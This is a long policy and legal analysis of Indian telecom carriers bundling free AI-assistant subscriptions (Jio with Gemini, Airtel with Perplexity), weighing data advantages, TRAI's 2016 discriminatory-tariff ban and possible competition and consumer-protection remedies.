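Indian languages provide the strongest argument for a lasting data advantage. More than half a billion people speak Hindi, but it makes up well under 1% of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Smaller languages have even less. Web pages also rarely show how people write to an assistant, which in India often means Hindi in Roman letters with English words mixed in. Millions of conversations would show this, along with the topics people care about and where the model misunderstood them.

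This advantage may be smaller than it seems for spoken language. By default, Google trains on transcripts of spoken conversations with Gemini, but not on the recordings. If the software transcribed accented speech incorrectly, the transcript is useless for learning that accent. Many people who claimed the offers may also write mostly in English, though no company has published the mix of languages.

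Rivals have several other sources of Indian-language data. *IndicLLMSuite* (Khan, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) is a public collection of 251 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 22 Indian languages, along with almost 75 million instruction-answer pairs. But roughly two-thirds of the text is machine-translated or otherwise synthetic, which shows how little original writing is available.

Synthetic data, which one model writes for another to learn from, can fill part of the gap. For *The Role of Synthetic Data in Multilingual, Multi-cultural AI systems*, Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) had large open models write 9.5 million training examples in 13 Indian languages, based on Wikipedia articles in each language. Models trained on these examples improved significantly at writing tasks, most of all in the languages with the least data. That weakens the scarcity argument where it seems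 strongest. But Wikipedia articles are a poor guide to what a shopkeeper would ask about a tax form, so data from real users still has an advantage there.

A rival can also collect real conversations without a carrier. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats, and released a million conversations. An Indian university or start-up could do the same in Hindi and Tamil. At the earlier estimate of ₹42 a month per free user, serving 100,000 people for a year would cost about ₹50 million, which is a lot for a small start-up but not for a government that wanted to make the data public.

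### Copying the improved model

Even if Jio's customers made Gemini better at Hindi, rivals could learn from the improved model without seeing the conversations. They could use distillation, in which a developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model on only 1,000 carefully chosen questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. It beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics problems by up to 27%. The open model was already strong, though, and a thousand examples would not turn a weak model into a good Hindi assistant.

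Distillation is riskier for an Indian start-up than these results suggest. OpenAI and Google forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and companies watch for violations. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A start-up that depends on Indian investors and courts might not want to take that risk. However, it can distil from open models whose licences permit it, and those models' developers can learn from the leaders too.

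Distillation lets a rival copy a model's answers, but it doesn't show the rival what people ask. A rival without users has to guess which questions matter and may miss the ones its own model handles worst. The companies with the most users keep an advantage here, but a few hundred thousand users may be enough to find the common problems.

### Whether a better model brings users back

The loop continues only if people notice that one assistant has improved. In the search experiment most of them didn't, and assistants improve so often that users could easily miss a gain from Indian conversations. A rival's new model can also overtake the improved assistant within months. The conversations also lose value with age, because a user's corrections to a 2025 model often concern mistakes that newer models no longer make.

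An assistant's data about a particular person gives a longer-lasting advantage, but people can take that data to a rival. People can import chats from other assistants into Gemini, and Google's notice includes those chats in the data it may use to improve its models. A ChatGPT user who imports two years of conversations into Gemini therefore gives Google some of the data that OpenAI gained by serving them.

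## Checking the deal against India's 2016 ban on content-based data pricing

A carrier deal could also break the law even if nobody shows that it harmed competition. In February 2016 TRAI banned carriers from charging different prices for data depending on what customers do online, because it wanted to stop schemes that made a few websites free. The ban probably doesn't cover the Airtel or Jio deal, because neither changes the price of data. But TRAI's explanation of the ban includes a sentence that a complainant could use to argue that it does.

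### The schemes that led to the ban

The dispute started when Airtel decided to charge separately for calls made over the internet, a plan it dropped after protests, according to Gadgets 360's *No surprise telecom operators back differential pricing for data services*. The protesters wanted net neutrality, the principle that a carrier should treat all internet traffic alike.

Carriers were also making some apps cheaper to use than others. The technology news site MediaNama described several of these schemes in a July 2016 letter to TRAI. Airtel had designed Airtel Zero, a platform open only to websites that paid it. Airtel, Idea and Vodafone offered data packs for WhatsApp or Facebook alone, or made Facebook or Twitter free.

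The best-known scheme was Facebook's Free Basics, which ran on Reliance Communications, a separate carrier from Jio. It gave people free access to some websites, and Facebook decided which ones could join. Supporters of such schemes expected people to discover the benefits of the internet and then pay for full access. Opponents replied that Facebook would choose what millions of new users saw.

TRAI opened a consultation on 9 December 2015 and received about 2.4 million comments, though most individuals' comments did not answer its questions. It issued the ban on 8 February 2016.

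### What the regulation forbids

Regulation 2(g) of TRAI's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* defines a discriminatory tariff as a carrier charging different tariffs for data services "based on the content accessed, transmitted or received by the consumer". Content includes applications and services, so an AI assistant counts.

Regulation 2(m) defines a tariff as the "rates and related conditions" on which a carrier provides data. The definition covers free data, refunds and any related fees, so a carrier cannot avoid the ban by charging the full price and refunding part of it.

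The main bans are in regulation 3(1), which bars a carrier from offering or charging discriminatory tariffs, and 3(2), which bars it from entering into any agreement, "by whatever name called", that has the effect of such tariffs. A contract between a carrier and an app company can therefore break the rule even if the carrier's price list looks neutral.

The ban has two exceptions. A carrier may set different prices on a closed network, where data never travels over the internet, unless it does so to evade the ban. It may also cut prices for emergency services or during a grave public emergency, but must tell TRAI within seven working days. According to the memorandum, a carrier may also give away a limited amount of data if customers can use it on the whole internet.

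TRAI can order a carrier to withdraw a tariff and pay ₹50,000 for each day of the breach, up to ₹5 million. Jio earns about ₹112 billion a month from its customers (524.4 million at ₹214 each), so the maximum payment is about two minutes' revenue and would matter far less than having to withdraw the offer.

The ban applies only to carriers, so OpenAI could give ChatGPT Go to every Indian without violating it, and Google could do the same with Gemini.

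### Gemini's data and ChatGPT's data

Suppose a customer pays ₹20 per gigabyte of data and uses one gigabyte on Gemini and one on ChatGPT in a month. The ₹20 is invented, but the subscription prices below are list prices.

| Arrangement | Data for Gemini | Data for ChatGPT | Google AI Pro | ChatGPT Go | Does the data price depend on the app? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | ₹20 | ₹20 | ₹1,950 | ₹399 | No |
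| Carrier zero-rates Gemini | ₹0 | ₹20 | ₹1,950 | ₹399 | Yes |
| Carrier refunds Gemini's data | ₹20, then ₹20 back | ₹20 | ₹1,950 | ₹399 | Yes |
| Carrier deal | ₹20 | ₹20 | ₹0 | ₹399 | No |

The second and third arrangements break the rule. The carrier deal does not seem to, because a gigabyte costs the same whichever assistant uses it. Yet the deal saves the customer ₹1,950 a month, almost a hundred times as much as zero-rating would, so it could influence the choice of assistant far more than the practice TRAI banned.

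The price of data matters even less on Jio, because customers who qualify for Gemini have unlimited 5G plans and pay nothing for an extra gigabyte over 5G, whichever app they use.

Zero-rating also gives an app an advantage when a customer's data allowance runs out. Norway's telecom regulator, which the campaign group SaveTheInternet.in quoted in its January 2016 submission to TRAI, objected that the exempt traffic would continue while the carrier slowed or blocked everything else. Neither Airtel nor Jio announced such an exemption for the assistant it gives away, so a customer who runs out of data has the same trouble opening Perplexity as ChatGPT.

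### The argument that the ban does not apply

The strict reading relies on the words "tariffs for data services", which appear in both 3(1) and 3(2). A Jio customer on the ₹349 plan pays the same price whether they use Gemini, ChatGPT or neither. Paragraph 14 of the memorandum describes the data service as the units of data a person consumes to access the internet. An AI subscription is a different service, which most people buy directly from the company that makes it.

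TRAI's press release supports the same conclusion. It describes the aim as making tariffs for internet access "content agnostic" (TRAI, 2016), and Jio's tariff already meets that description.

The consultation that followed the ban also concentrated on the cost of data. According to SFLC.in, a digital rights group, TRAI asked on 19 May 2016 whether a platform independent of the carriers could give users free data or reimburse them without breaking the new rule. The Centre for Internet & Society listed the models TRAI suggested as rewards of free data for certain uses, no data charges for certain content, and refunds of data charges. It thought these were very similar to Free Basics and Airtel Zero. All three of these borderline models changed what people paid for data.

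A broader reading of the ban would also prohibit many ordinary perks. If making an app's subscription cheaper were enough to violate it, carriers could not include Netflix in their plans, and Jio could not offer Canva. A complainant would have to explain why TRAI should treat Gemini differently or accept that those bundles would be banned too.

### The argument that the ban does apply

Paragraph 30 of the memorandum is the strongest basis for a complaint. Under the principle that carriers may not do indirectly what they may not do directly, it bars arrangements that "in effect make accessing some content cheaper", through refunds "or other methods". Using Google AI Pro requires both data and a subscription, and Jio's deal cuts their total cost by ₹1,950 a month, which makes access cheaper in the everyday sense.

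A complainant could also cite the "related conditions" in the definition of a tariff. A free Gemini subscription comes with some Jio plans and not others, so it looks like one of the terms on which Jio sells data. If TRAI accepted that, Jio would also have to defend the offer's first three weeks, when only customers aged 18 to 25 could claim it. The Telecommunication Tariff Order of 1999 forbids carriers to discriminate between subscribers of the same class or to classify them arbitrarily, but a discount for young people is not obviously arbitrary.

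Google's partner is Reliance Intelligence rather than the carrier, Jio, but that may not matter under the ban. Customers claim the offer in Jio's app and keep it by staying on a Jio plan, so Jio must have agreed to take part.

The strict reading is better overall. Paragraph 30 first describes arrangements with "the same effect as charging discriminatory tariffs", then mentions cheaper access as an illustration. The memorandum explains the regulation without adding to it, and the regulation refers to tariffs for data. Someone who receives Gemini free still pays the same for data as everyone else on the plan.

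TRAI could still choose the broad reading, because the regulation makes its decision final on both what the rules mean and whether a carrier has broken them. A carrier would probably fight such a decision. Airtel and Idea took TRAI to the telecom tribunal over Jio's long free launch offer, according to domain-b's *Airtel asks Trai for fresh consultations on predatory pricing, IUC compliance* (2018).

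### Small changes that would break the rule

A carrier could easily make a lawful deal unlawful. If Jio stopped counting Gemini's data against a 4G allowance, it would be zero-rating. If it charged Gemini users ₹329 for a plan that cost everyone else ₹349, it would be charging for data based on the app they used.

A reward is harder to judge. If Airtel gave 10 GB of extra data, usable on any site, to customers who asked Perplexity a question every day, the data itself would be neutral, but customers would earn it by using one particular app. The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi considered such rewards in its *Comments to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India* and argued that they might discriminate between apps because people are reluctant to switch.

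Jio could also run an assistant on servers inside its own network and charge nothing for the data. That might fit the exception for closed networks, but TRAI would ask whether the purpose was to evade the ban. An assistant that searches the web would be less likely to qualify, since it needs the internet to answer.

Giving one assistant a faster connection would be a question of traffic management, not price. Carriers could now realistically do this through network slicing, which reserves part of a 5G network for some customers and is used in Airtel's Priority Postpaid plan. Airtel told the government that the plan involved no discrimination by content and no commercial arrangement with content providers, according to *Airtel tells DoT that its priority postpaid service is fully compliant*. It could not make the second claim about Perplexity, a content provider with which it has a commercial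 arrangement.

### What TRAI has said since the offers began

TRAI does not appear to have commented publicly on free AI subscriptions. Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) reported draft TRAI guidelines that would make carriers answerable for the AI they use in their networks and services, including AI they buy from vendors. A free subscription probably falls outside these guidelines, since the customer uses Gemini through a Google account and Jio doesn't use it to serve the customer. TRAI could clarify this in the final version.

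In a September 2026 speech, TRAI chairman Anil Kumar Lahoti called for human oversight and records of AI decisions in networks, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026).

TRAI's response to network slicing better indicates how it might approach AI bundles. *TRAI sees no immediate net neutrality concerns* reported that TRAI's preliminary assessment of Airtel's Priority Postpaid plan found no sign of a breach, though TRAI went on to examine whether other customers would get worse service. The Pioneer's *TRAI issues draft service quality norms* (2026) reported that in August 2026 TRAI proposed letting carriers charge different rates for 4G and 5G. TRAI seems comfortable with price differences that don't depend on the app.

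The regulator has also intervened in bundles. It ordered carriers to sell plans without data to people who only want calls and texts (Hindustan Times, *Airtel, Jio, Vodafone Idea must offer voice, SMS-only plans from October 21*, 2026). A similar order for AI would require carriers to offer a plan without the AI subscription. That would do little for Jio's customers, because Jio added Gemini to its existing ₹349 plan at no extra charge.

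Outside TRAI, several writers have called this a gap in the rules. The Secretariat pointed out that net neutrality rules prevent preferential data rates but do not cover AI bundled with general mobile plans. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *India's Telecom-AI Bundles* (2025), argued that existing regulations were not designed for these bundles and that TRAI should extend its standards to the AI providers. Reinterpreting the 2016 regulation would not be enough to do that, since it binds only carriers.

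Business Standard's *Telecom leaders call for net neutrality relook, flexibility in 5G slicing* (2026) reported that executives from Airtel and Vodafone asked for a net neutrality framework that gives them more freedom over 5G slicing, while MediaNama's Nikhil Pahwa warned that treating traffic differently could hinder innovation.

### Which of TRAI's reasons apply to AI subscriptions

If the ban doesn't cover AI subscriptions, TRAI could still extend it. In *Against the undermining of discriminatory tariffs regulation* (2016), Ranganathan urged TRAI to treat business models that fall outside the regulation the same way if they risk similar harm. The case for doing so now depends on which reasons for the original ban also apply to a free assistant.

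The reason in paragraph 20 applies almost unchanged. Large companies have more bargaining power with carriers than small ones, so deals that favour particular content can make it harder for new companies to enter. To match Google's offer for one in ten of Jio's 5G customers, a start-up would have to serve about 27 million people free for eighteen months, which would cost ₹7.2 billion (about $80 million) at the lowest estimate of ₹15 per person per month.

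Airtel's choice of Perplexity, on the other hand, shows that a carrier deal can strengthen a challenger. But Perplexity already had wealthy investors and deals with carriers elsewhere, so its success with Airtel doesn't show that a new Indian company could get a similar deal.

Paragraph 20 raises a further concern about carriers that compete with the content they deliver. That concern applies more to Jio, whose parent group also sells Gemini to businesses, than to Airtel, which has a deal with Perplexity.

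TRAI's concern about first-time users, in paragraph 19, applies much less to this deal. TRAI worried that a carrier's selection of content would form these users' whole idea of what was online. TelecomLead's *Telecoms ask TRAI to offer freedom to fix differential data tariffs* put the number of Indians who had never connected to the internet at 700 million. A Jio customer with an unlimited 5G plan can already use the whole internet, including every rival assistant. TRAI accepted, in paragraph 24.1, that such distortion might not be a major concern in a country where most people were already online.

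A complainant could answer that most Indians are new to AI assistants, even if they are not new to the internet. The technology analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told Analytics India Magazine that "the illusion of discovery disappears" when Jio users default to Gemini and Airtel users to Perplexity. The worry is reasonable, but neither assistant became the default for most customers. ChatGPT still had more Indian users than the two combined in January 2026.

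Paragraph 19 also questions how people who can't afford the internet would move from a free selection to full access. Jio customers who can't afford Gemini after the free period face a milder version of this problem, because they can still use a free assistant, while people who had only Free Basics couldn't use anything else online without buying data.

Paragraph 21 describes internet access as an "experience good", which people can judge only after using it. TRAI concluded that telling customers more about a restricted plan would not protect them, because many would not understand what they were missing. An AI assistant is also an experience good, but a free year gives customers a long trial, so the argument mostly favours the deals. TRAI's point is more relevant to things customers can't judge by using the assistant, such as what happens to their conversations.

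TRAI's technical argument for the ban does not apply to this deal. The regulator feared that letting carriers price data by content would undermine a network in which each carrier depends on many others to deliver data. A free AI subscription does not change how Jio or anyone else moves data.

The memorandum also connects the ban with free speech, which in Indian law includes the right to receive a range of views. This argument could apply more strongly to assistants than to websites, because an assistant often gives one answer where a search gives a list of sources. But it would support limiting one assistant's share of users, and the carrier deals leave people free to ask another.

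TRAI's last reason concerns enforcement. Paragraph 27 draws on the legal scholar Barbara van Schewick to list three problems with judging each case separately. Carriers don't know in advance what TRAI will allow, each investigation takes time and money, and richer companies are better able to fight a case. Investigating AI bundles would take less time and money because there have been only a few large ones, while carriers could invent new data packs every month. The other two problems remain. An Indian start-up that complained about Jio would face both Reliance and Google, and neither side can be sure today how TRAI would read paragraph 30.

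In 2016 NASSCOM, the software industry's association, also proposed a rule between a ban and case-by-case review. According to SaveTheInternet.in, it wanted to forbid carriers to charge less for a paying partner's content except in promotions of up to three months. The proposal concerned data prices, but both AI offers last several times longer than that limit.

### What zero-rating did in other countries

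The filings to TRAI contain more opinion than measurement. SaveTheInternet.in quoted a World Bank report that called schemes such as Free Basics "the antithesis of net neutrality and a distortion of markets". It also quoted the carrier MTS, which told TRAI that studies across many markets had often found that price differences benefit consumers. But those studies may have covered student discounts or cheaper night calls, so they are weak evidence about what happens to a messaging app when its rival is free.

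Among the jurisdictions TRAI considered, the Netherlands and Chile had banned differential pricing outright, while the United States and the European Union judged cases individually. Comparing them would be hard because countries that ban zero-rating may also differ from the others in income, carrier competition and data prices.

As a more direct test, MediaNama asked TRAI to make carriers publish usage data, so that people could compare the growth of zero-rated services such as Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter with that of WeChat and Line, which carriers did not favour. This comparison would have been useful but not conclusive, because carriers tend to choose apps that are already popular. Comparing Twitter's growth on a carrier that made it free with its growth on one that didn't would remove much of that problem.

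Even good usage data would miss companies that never started. MediaNama asked how anyone could prove that the need for a carrier deal had kept a start-up from launching. The same difficulty affects AI bundles, and it is a valid argument for a general rule. But it can justify banning almost anything, so a regulator should want supporting evidence, such as particular plans that founders or investors abandoned.

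In their *Counter Comments* (2016), the carrier associations COAI and AUSPI described their members as a gateway to the internet, not a gatekeeper, and argued that no special tariff could influence the popularity of a website or app. Perplexity's downloads and users surged after Airtel's offer, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. A free subscription is not a tariff, but a carrier can clearly make an app more popular, at least for a while.

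### Data growth after the Indian ban

Airtel told TRAI in 2016 that data use had grown more slowly since the ban. It blamed the loss of sample packs, which had let new users try the internet, and said that only two of every six new smartphones were going online. MediaNama replied that Airtel had offered no evidence. In the quarter when the ban began, Airtel's 3G and 4G users had risen to 35.46 million, 80% more than a year earlier, and data use on its network had grown by 69%.

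Those figures show fast growth, but 80% would still be a slowdown if users had been growing by 100% a year before the ban. MediaNama acknowledged that it couldn't check whether growth had slowed, because Airtel had changed how it reported 3G and 4G users. The quarter was also a poor test, since the ban was in force for only 53 of its 91 days and let customers keep using existing packs for up to six months.

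Those six months ended on 8 August 2016. Four weeks later Jio began its free launch, which ran until the end of March 2017. Bharti Airtel's *Response to Consultation Paper on Review of Telecom Consumer Protection Regulation 2012* (2024) credits the new entrant of 2016 with free calls, cheap data and a drastic fall in tariffs. The ban was therefore fully in effect for only four weeks before Jio began giving data away, which is too short a period to measure either harm or benefit.

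The growth in internet use after the ban weakens the carriers' claim that they needed zero-rating to bring Indians online. Jio's free data worked on the whole internet, which the ban allowed, and it attracted tens of millions of people within months. Supporters of the ban can argue that it pushed carriers to compete on the price of all data rather than on access to a few apps. But Jio had a new network to fill and a rich parent company to fund it, and it might have made the same offer even if TRAI had never acted.

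## Choosing a remedy

Any remedy now has to deal with people who already have the subscription. Both carriers have closed their offers to new customers, but the last Jio subscriptions run until about May 2028. Suppose a million of those customers have ten months left, value Gemini at ₹200 a month and cost Google ₹80 a month to serve. If a regulator ended their subscriptions today, the customers would lose a service worth ₹2 billion to them and Google would save ₹800 million. A sensible remedy therefore lets the current free periods run out and changes either what happens when they end or the terms of the next deal.

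### Leaving the deal alone and collecting data

An authority that finds no harm can still ask for records that outsiders lack, such as activations, monthly use and renewals. TRAI can demand information from carriers, but Google and Perplexity hold most of these figures. The CCI can compel both companies to answer in a formal investigation, whereas its market studies rely mostly on cooperation. Business Today reported in July that the CCI might study the digital economy (*CCI may consider market study on digital economy*, 2026), and such a study could cover carrier deals.

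Monitoring the market is the cheapest remedy and keeps free access intact, but a small rival could go out of business while the authority is still collecting data. Jio's offer opened and closed in about a year, so a two-year study would have come too late to affect it. Publishing detailed monthly figures could also do harm by helping Google and OpenAI follow each other's moves, so yearly totals would be safer.

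### Banning exclusivity

The CCI can order companies to change an agreement that harms competition, and it could follow the American judgment that barred exclusive contracts for Gemini.

A ban on exclusivity clauses should also cover payments that depend on exclusivity. Suppose Google paid Jio ₹20 a month per active user if Gemini were the only assistant in Jio's app, and ₹5 otherwise. With 50 million users, Jio would lose ₹750 million a month by adding a rival, so it would probably keep rivals out even if the contract allowed them.

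The same ban could backfire if applied to Airtel. Airtel promoted Perplexity partly because no other carrier could offer it. Without that advantage, Airtel might have promoted Perplexity less, and a challenger with few Indian users would have lost its best way to gain more. There is a stronger case for banning clauses that stop a large carrier from dealing with other AI companies.

### Selling the same plan without the subscription

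TRAI tried compulsory unbundling in December 2024, when it required each carrier to sell at least one plan with calls and texts but no data. According to the memorandum to the April draft of TRAI's *Telecom Consumers Protection (Thirteenth Amendment) Regulations, 2026* (2026), this failed because carriers offered only a few such plans, mostly lasting about 80 days or a year, so low-income customers had to pay a large sum at once. The carriers also set high prices at first and cut them only after customers complained.

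TRAI released stricter rules on 21 September 2026, after receiving 1,132 responses to its draft, according to Free Press Journal's *TRAI Revises Telecom Rules, Mandates Shorter Validity Recharge Plans For Voice, SMS*. They took effect on 21 October. Business Standard's *TRAI releases Telecom Consumer Protection Amendment* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- For every plan length of 30 days or less that a carrier sells with data, it must also sell one without data.
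- At least one plan without data must renew on the same date each month.
- The price must be lower than that of the bundled plan, by a "largely proportional" amount.

Carriers must also sell at least one longer plan without data, Hindustan Times reported. The draft would have required a matching plan for every length.

Kanchwala's *Jio Rolls Out Voice-Only Prepaid Plans From ₹147, Comes With No Data* and *Airtel Adds Three Voice-&-SMS-Only Prepaid Plans, Priced From ₹185 To ₹206* list the carriers' new prices. The 84-day plans in the last row come from Jagran's *Jio vs Airtel* (2026).

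| Length of plan without data | Jio | Airtel | Jio, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 days | ₹147 | None listed | ₹6.68 |
| 28 days | ₹177 | ₹185 | ₹6.32 |
| 30 days | ₹196 | ₹203 | ₹6.53 |
| One calendar month | ₹197 | ₹206 | Varies |
| 84 days | ₹448 | ₹469 | ₹5.33 |

So far, giving up data saves Jio customers only ₹12, or about 6%, on a 28-day plan that costs ₹189 with 2 GB. The larger benefit is that someone who wants only calls can now pay ₹177 at a time instead of ₹448, though the daily price is almost a fifth higher. Six weeks is too short to tell whether the rules will affect the price of bundled plans. The rules also give carriers a reason to stop selling short plans with data, because a carrier that drops a 22-day bundle no longer has to sell a 22-day plan without data.

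The rules separate data from calls but don't cover bundled software. Airtel's ₹469 plan, for example, has no data but includes a year of Adobe Express Premium, a design tool. TRAI would need a new rule to separate AI subscriptions from phone plans. It probably has the power to make one, because it can check whether the prices carriers set are transparent and non-discriminatory (Business Standard, *Plan for everyone*, 2026).

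Setting the discount for a plan without the AI subscription would be much harder than for one without data. A ₹349 plan cannot fall by Gemini's list price of ₹1,950. TRAI could use the cost of serving a user, perhaps ₹42 a month, but if Google bears that cost, Jio saves nothing when a customer goes without Gemini. If 100 million customers took the cheaper plan, Jio would lose ₹4.2 billion a month, nearly 4% of its revenue from customers. Jio could avoid that loss by dropping the AI subscription from every plan, but then everyone who wanted it would lose free access. It could also raise the price of the bundle and offer the old price as the discounted one. Compulsory unbundling makes sense only if a carrier raised its prices when it added the subscription, which Jio did not.

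### Asking again before the first charge

A rule could require the AI company to get the customer's consent shortly before the free period ends, and to cancel the subscription if the customer does not answer. The Central Consumer Protection Authority, which acts against unfair sales practices, could enforce this. Its 2023 guidelines on manipulative design already treat forcing people to give payment details for a free subscription as a "subscription trap". Perplexity's request for cards from Airtel customers midway through their free year is an obvious case to investigate.

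The duty on companies may soon get stricter. Business Standard's *Search rankings* (2026) reported that from January 2027, digital platforms will have to show that their design lets consumers make an informed choice, in addition to disclosing the facts. If the rule covers AI subscriptions, it will take effect before Jio's first free periods end in April.

A company that asks for consent loses the money it would have earned from people who forgot to cancel. In the earlier example, five of every 100 people who took the free year paid by accident. If each paid ₹399 for two months before noticing, the company would collect ₹3,990, or about ₹40 for each of the 100. That is roughly enough to serve everyone for one month at ₹42 each. A company that relied on this money might therefore offer eleven free months instead of twelve, which seems a fair trade for ending accidental payments. Some people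 who wanted to continue would also miss the request for consent, but they could sign up again.

### Making chat history and files portable

If stored history keeps people from leaving, an authority could require a one-click transfer of that history to a rival. No Indian regulator has a clear general power to do this, because the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people no right to move their data between companies. The CCI could order it after finding an abuse, or accept it as a commitment.

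Requiring AI companies to let users transfer their chats to another assistant would probably bring a modest benefit, since users can already download their chats or ask the old assistant for a summary. A transfer tool also makes it easier for thieves to copy years of private conversations. And since Google can learn from chats that people import into Gemini, the requirement might speed up the decline of the challengers it is meant to help.

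A full storage account is the strongest source of lock-in for Jio's customers. Google could keep accepting their new email for six months after the free period ends, while they move or delete files. Google would have to provide some extra storage and would lose some renewals, but this would address the lock-in more directly than making chats portable would.

### Separating carrier data from AI data

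Regulators could also require carriers and AI companies to keep their customer records separate. From May 2027 the Data Protection Board, which enforces the 2023 Act, will be able to act against companies that combine personal data without proper consent. The CCI tried a similar remedy under competition law in 2024, when it barred WhatsApp for five years from sharing user data with other Meta companies for advertising, but an appeal tribunal later lifted the ban.

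Separation would do little to reduce the data advantage, because carriers don't seem to receive customers' conversations with the AI. A complete ban on data sharing would also block the membership status that Jio needs to run the offer. A narrower order could allow Jio to share that status and forbid everything else, such as browsing records or phone numbers that the customer didn't agree to share.

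A more helpful order would let Gemini users refuse to have their data used for training without losing Gemini's connection to their email. Google would lose some training data and might respond by limiting what free users get.

### Opening the offer to every AI company

A regulator could require a carrier to let any AI company give away subscriptions through the carrier's app on the same terms. TRAI could write such a rule for all carriers, extending the principle behind the 2016 ban from data prices to subscriptions. The CCI could impose the requirement on a single carrier after finding foreclosure.

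TRAI's experience is with discrimination between customers. The Pioneer's *TRAI to probe complaints against Vodafone-Idea* (2026) reported that TRAI would examine a rival carrier's complaint, which cited TRAI's past position against special prices for people who switch from another network. To judge whether Jio had treated two AI companies equally, TRAI would have to compare contracts in a market it doesn't regulate.

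Equal terms would also favour established AI companies over start-ups. If the terms are eighteen free months at the AI company's expense, OpenAI and Meta can accept them, but an Indian start-up would need about ₹7.2 billion to serve a tenth of Jio's 5G customers. Customers would probably choose the name they already knew, so a menu of assistants in India would mainly favour ChatGPT. In the search-engine experiment, asking Google users to choose a search engine had almost no effect.

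Google would also have less reason to offer a long free subscription. Part of what it gained from Jio was being the assistant that Jio promoted, and if every rival got the same place in the app, Google might offer six months instead of eighteen. A carrier could instead pay each AI company a fixed amount for every customer who picks its assistant, which would let small companies take part. But Jio may have paid nothing for Gemini, and would probably rather drop the free subscription than start paying.

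### The dispute over an ex ante rule

Most of these remedies require the CCI to prove a violation first. The draft Digital Competition Bill, which a government committee published in March 2024, would have removed this requirement for the largest companies by banning nine practices in advance. Bhandari described the bill in August 2025 as recently withdrawn, and in July 2026 Business Today referred to the government's work on it in the past tense.

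To qualify, a company would have had to meet one of several size thresholds, such as Indian turnover of ₹40 billion or a market value of $75 billion. It would also have needed at least 10 million users or 10,000 business customers in India for a service on the Bill's list, which included search engines, operating systems and cloud services, but not AI assistants or mobile connections. The CCI could also have named companies below these thresholds.

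| Company | Large enough? | Does it run a listed service? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes, through Search and Android |
| OpenAI | Yes | Only if ChatGPT counted as a search engine |
| Perplexity | No, by its 2025 valuation | Possibly, as a search engine |
| Jio | Yes | Not for its mobile connections |

The Bill would probably not have covered the Jio deal, even for Google. Its ban on bundling applied to what a company attaches to its own listed service, and a Jio customer gets Gemini by buying a phone plan, not by using Google Search. To cover such deals, a future version would have to add AI assistants to the list of services and include bundles that a partner sells.

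Supporters such as Abhineet Nayyar think enforcement after the fact comes too late. The committee also feared that bundling a must-have product with others would shut out smaller rivals. The CCI's record supports the concern about speed. Business Standard reported in *CCI closes antitrust inquiry against Google over real-money gaming apps* (2026) that the CCI ordered an investigation into Google's treatment of these apps in November 2024 and closed it in September 2026. The investigation lasted longer than Jio's free period. In August, Business Standard warned in *CCI faces quorum crunch as MCA moves to fill two member vacancies* (2026) that the CCI could fall to two members, which might hold up antitrust cases.

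Bhandari objected that the committee never assessed the Bill's economic impact. He also pointed out that a bundle would have been unlawful merely because a designated company offered it, with no chance for the company to show a legitimate business reason.

CUTS, an Indian consumer and policy research group, prefers to use existing law. In The Pioneer's *CUTS urges CCI, Govt to probe anti-competitive practices in cloud markets* (2026), its associate director Ujjwal Kumar favoured "evidence-led enforcement" and the newer provisions for commitments and settlements, which let companies resolve a case by changing their conduct. He was discussing cloud services, so his argument may not fully apply to AI, but it fits carrier deals fairly well because there have been few of them and regulators could answer many of the questions by reading the contracts.

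Commitments could shorten a case considerably. Business Standard's *CCI revises commitment rules as Google, IndiGo proposals await decision* (2026) reported that the CCI now allows 180 days in total to consider a commitment proposal. But a company has little reason to offer commitments until the CCI opens an investigation, so the approach works only if the CCI is willing to open one early.

TRAI's experience with plans that exclude data is a problem for supporters of advance rules. TRAI did not have to prove harm, but almost two years passed between its first rule and the one that closed the gaps, about as long as the Google case took. A general rule on AI bundles might need similar correction, and AI products change much faster than phone plans.

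### The Jio and Google deal under each finding

For the Jio deal, an assessor could match its findings to orders as follows.

| Finding | Possible order | Who could make it | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users also use rivals, and nobody is shut out | None, but yearly figures on use and renewals | CCI and TRAI | Harm may come before the figures do |
| Google is dominant and priced below cost to remove rivals | No new free period beyond a short trial, while current ones run out | CCI | New customers lose free access |
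| The contract keeps other assistants off Jio's app | Remove the clause and any payment with the same effect | CCI | Google may offer Jio less next time |
| Jio is dominant and the bundle itself shuts rivals out | Offer other assistants on equal terms | CCI | Mostly helps OpenAI and Meta, and free periods get shorter |
| People pay because they forgot, or to keep their files | Consent before the first charge, and six more months of working email | Consumer authority for consent, CCI commitment for storage | Google earns less and may give less away |
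| Google gains a lasting data advantage | Let users refuse training without losing features | CCI, or the Data Protection Board if consent was invalid | Does not undo past training |
| The offer breaks the 2016 ban | Withdraw it | TRAI | Puts streaming and design-tool bundles at risk too |

The order on predatory pricing needs the strongest evidence, because it takes something valuable from customers in return for competition that may not develop. The consent requirement needs the least, because it is worth having even if Google has no market power, and it doesn't reduce what anyone receives during the free period. An assessor that finds both an exclusive contract and careless renewals can order remedies for both without changing the price.

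Timing is another reason to prefer consent. If the CCI opened a case in December 2026 and took as long as it did over gaming apps, it would finish in about October 2028, five months after the last free Jio subscriptions end. Even if Google offered commitments immediately, the CCI might not decide until June 2027, after the first free Jio subscriptions end in April 2027.
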